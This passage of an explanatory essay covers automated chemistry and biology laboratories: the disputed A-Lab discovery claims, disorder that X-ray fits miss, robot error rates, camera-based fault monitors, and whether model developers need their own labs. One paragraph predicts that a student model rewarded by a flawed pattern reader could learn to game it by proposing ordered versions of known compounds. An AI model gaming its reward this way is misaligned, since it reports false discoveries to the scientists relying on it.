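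The most common problem concerns how elements share positions in a crystal. The database's calculations assign each position to one element, but in real crystals two similar elements often occupy the same set of positions at random. Chemists usually regard this disordered crystal as a different material from the ordered one, even when both contain the same elements in the same proportions.

One of A-Lab's targets was an ordered compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Chemists had reported a disordered version in the 1980s. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the disordered version and some tin oxide, so the pattern was not evidence of a new compound.

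In other cases X-rays could distinguish the two versions. The predicted compound Mg₃NiO₄ should have produced an extra peak near 21°, but the measured pattern had none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. That is about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, close to the value expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms.

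Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided more data to support the identifications. He accepted that a person could interpret the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, then analysed the patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Other scientists reviewed this analysis for the journal. The corrected total is 36 compounds from 57 targets. Leeman and colleagues' table also covers 36 samples, but this is a coincidence.

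The correction doesn't settle the whole dispute, because the two groups use different standards. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, and at least 90% of A-Lab's reported successes were right by that standard. The critics require a new material to differ demonstrably from known ones, and none of the successes did. The critics' standard is better for judging a claim of discovery, but the more lenient one is reasonable for testing whether robots can carry out a recipe and roughly recognise what comes out.

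### Why a good fit can be a wrong answer

A-Lab's reading failed in much the same way as the Django test that tried only a text password, because an X-ray pattern can fit both an ordered crystal and a disordered one. For the tin and antimony compound, a program that checks only the fit would accept either version almost equally often. Even if the program were excellent at telling the compound from its starting powders, its J for telling the two versions apart would be close to zero, and reading the same pattern again would not help.

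The problem is worse for less symmetrical structures, which have more adjustable details and so can match a pattern more closely without being correct. Leeman and colleagues therefore recommend trying to explain a pattern with known materials before claiming a new one. *Dara* (2025) describes software that considers several explanations of a pattern instead of settling on one.

A student model rewarded by such a reader could learn to exploit it by proposing ordered versions of known disordered compounds. The laboratory would keep making the known compounds and reporting success. This trick would work across many combinations of elements, like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments. Nobody seems to have trained a model this way, so this is a prediction.

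### Newer evidence on errors

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested how often predicted compounds form, with people making the samples and carefully examining their patterns. They melted together the elements for 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so. Six formed a predicted structure, and ten formed a disordered version of one. A reader that could not detect disorder but was otherwise perfect would have reported 16 successes, ten of them wrong.

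Only three of the six were clearly new compounds. The researchers found another two in the older literature, but only after a more thorough search. One of these was in a standard crystal database, but the prediction database still labelled it "theoretical". Checking whether a material is new can therefore go wrong even when the X-ray reading is right.

Success rates vary widely with the type of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of 15. In their own test, about 9% of targets formed clearly new compounds. At that rate, if a reader accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, about half of the discoveries it reports would be false.

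Robots can also spoil an experiment without reporting an error. A-Lab recorded hardware problems in about 3.9% of operations over 18 months, but that figure excludes any that went unnoticed. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied a low-cost robot that measures out liquids but has no sensor to confirm that it has done so. If it delivers too little of an ingredient, the recipe looks poor, and the model may avoid it in the next round.

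Researchers added a camera and an AI monitor, then deliberately introduced faults. The monitor detected a missing pipette tip in all five trials. It caught three of five incomplete deliveries of red dye and three of five of yellow dye, but none of the five with water, which was barely visible to the camera. A more expensive setting, in which a vision-language model checked every well, caught all the dye faults but only one of the five with water.

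The instructions can be faulty too. Setty and colleagues collected 11 protocols that were supposed to be correct, mostly the robot maker's own tutorials, and found that two reused pipette tips in a way that could contaminate samples. GPT-5 also made a few mistakes in the Ginkgo project. In one of its plates, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. The fault was obvious because no protein formed, but a smaller error might have looked like a real result.

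*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review, describes robustness, safety and reproducibility as bigger obstacles than the number of experiments a laboratory needs. Instruments drift and ingredients age, so the same mixture can give a different yield a month later. Repeated controls can reveal this, and every Ginkgo plate included some. There still seems to be no general figure for how often automated laboratories reach a wrong conclusion.

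### Whether a developer needs its own laboratory

Anyone can use a published recipe. Smith and colleagues list the ingredients of their six best mixtures. Ginkgo sells an improved mixture, according to ManufacturingTomorrow. A student model could learn the $422 recipe without running any new tests.

GPT-5 benefited from other people's results in the same way. It had already suggested several ingredients that proved important in the previous record-holders' paper, but it beat their record only after reading the paper. It learned partly from the paper, and laboratory experiments checked its proposals. People's improvements to the DNA and lysate also helped.

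A full record of the experiments is more useful than a list of winners. In round 6, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. Half of the six published winners contain spermidine, so the list of winners alone would not show this difference. The comparison suggests what to test next, but it doesn't prove that spermidine caused the difference, since the mixtures may have differed in other ways.

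Raw measurements are also more useful than verdicts. Leeman and colleagues reached their conclusions about A-Lab by recovering the data from its published graphs, without making any new samples. A student trained only on A-Lab's original list of successes would have learned its mistakes. A better reader with access to the diffraction patterns could correct many of those mistakes, although some would need a different kind of measurement.

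A student can't learn from its teacher's records whether its own new ideas work. Even a good recipe may not work for a slightly different task. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six formed in large enough amounts to show up clearly in a standard laboratory test. Someone who wanted one of the other six would have to run more experiments.

The developer could rent a laboratory instead of building one, since Ginkgo's laboratory takes instructions over the internet. Renting would provide thousands of tests, but the developer would still wait for each round. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Kelly thinks AI systems will gain an advantage by sharing findings directly instead of waiting a year or two for papers. He has a commercial interest in that future, but if he is right, developers outside such a network would learn from older results.

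These laboratories are much better suited to comparing a finished student with its teacher. The comparison may take thousands of tests, as it would for protein binders, but no test depends on another's result, so robots could make and measure both models' designs side by side in a single round.
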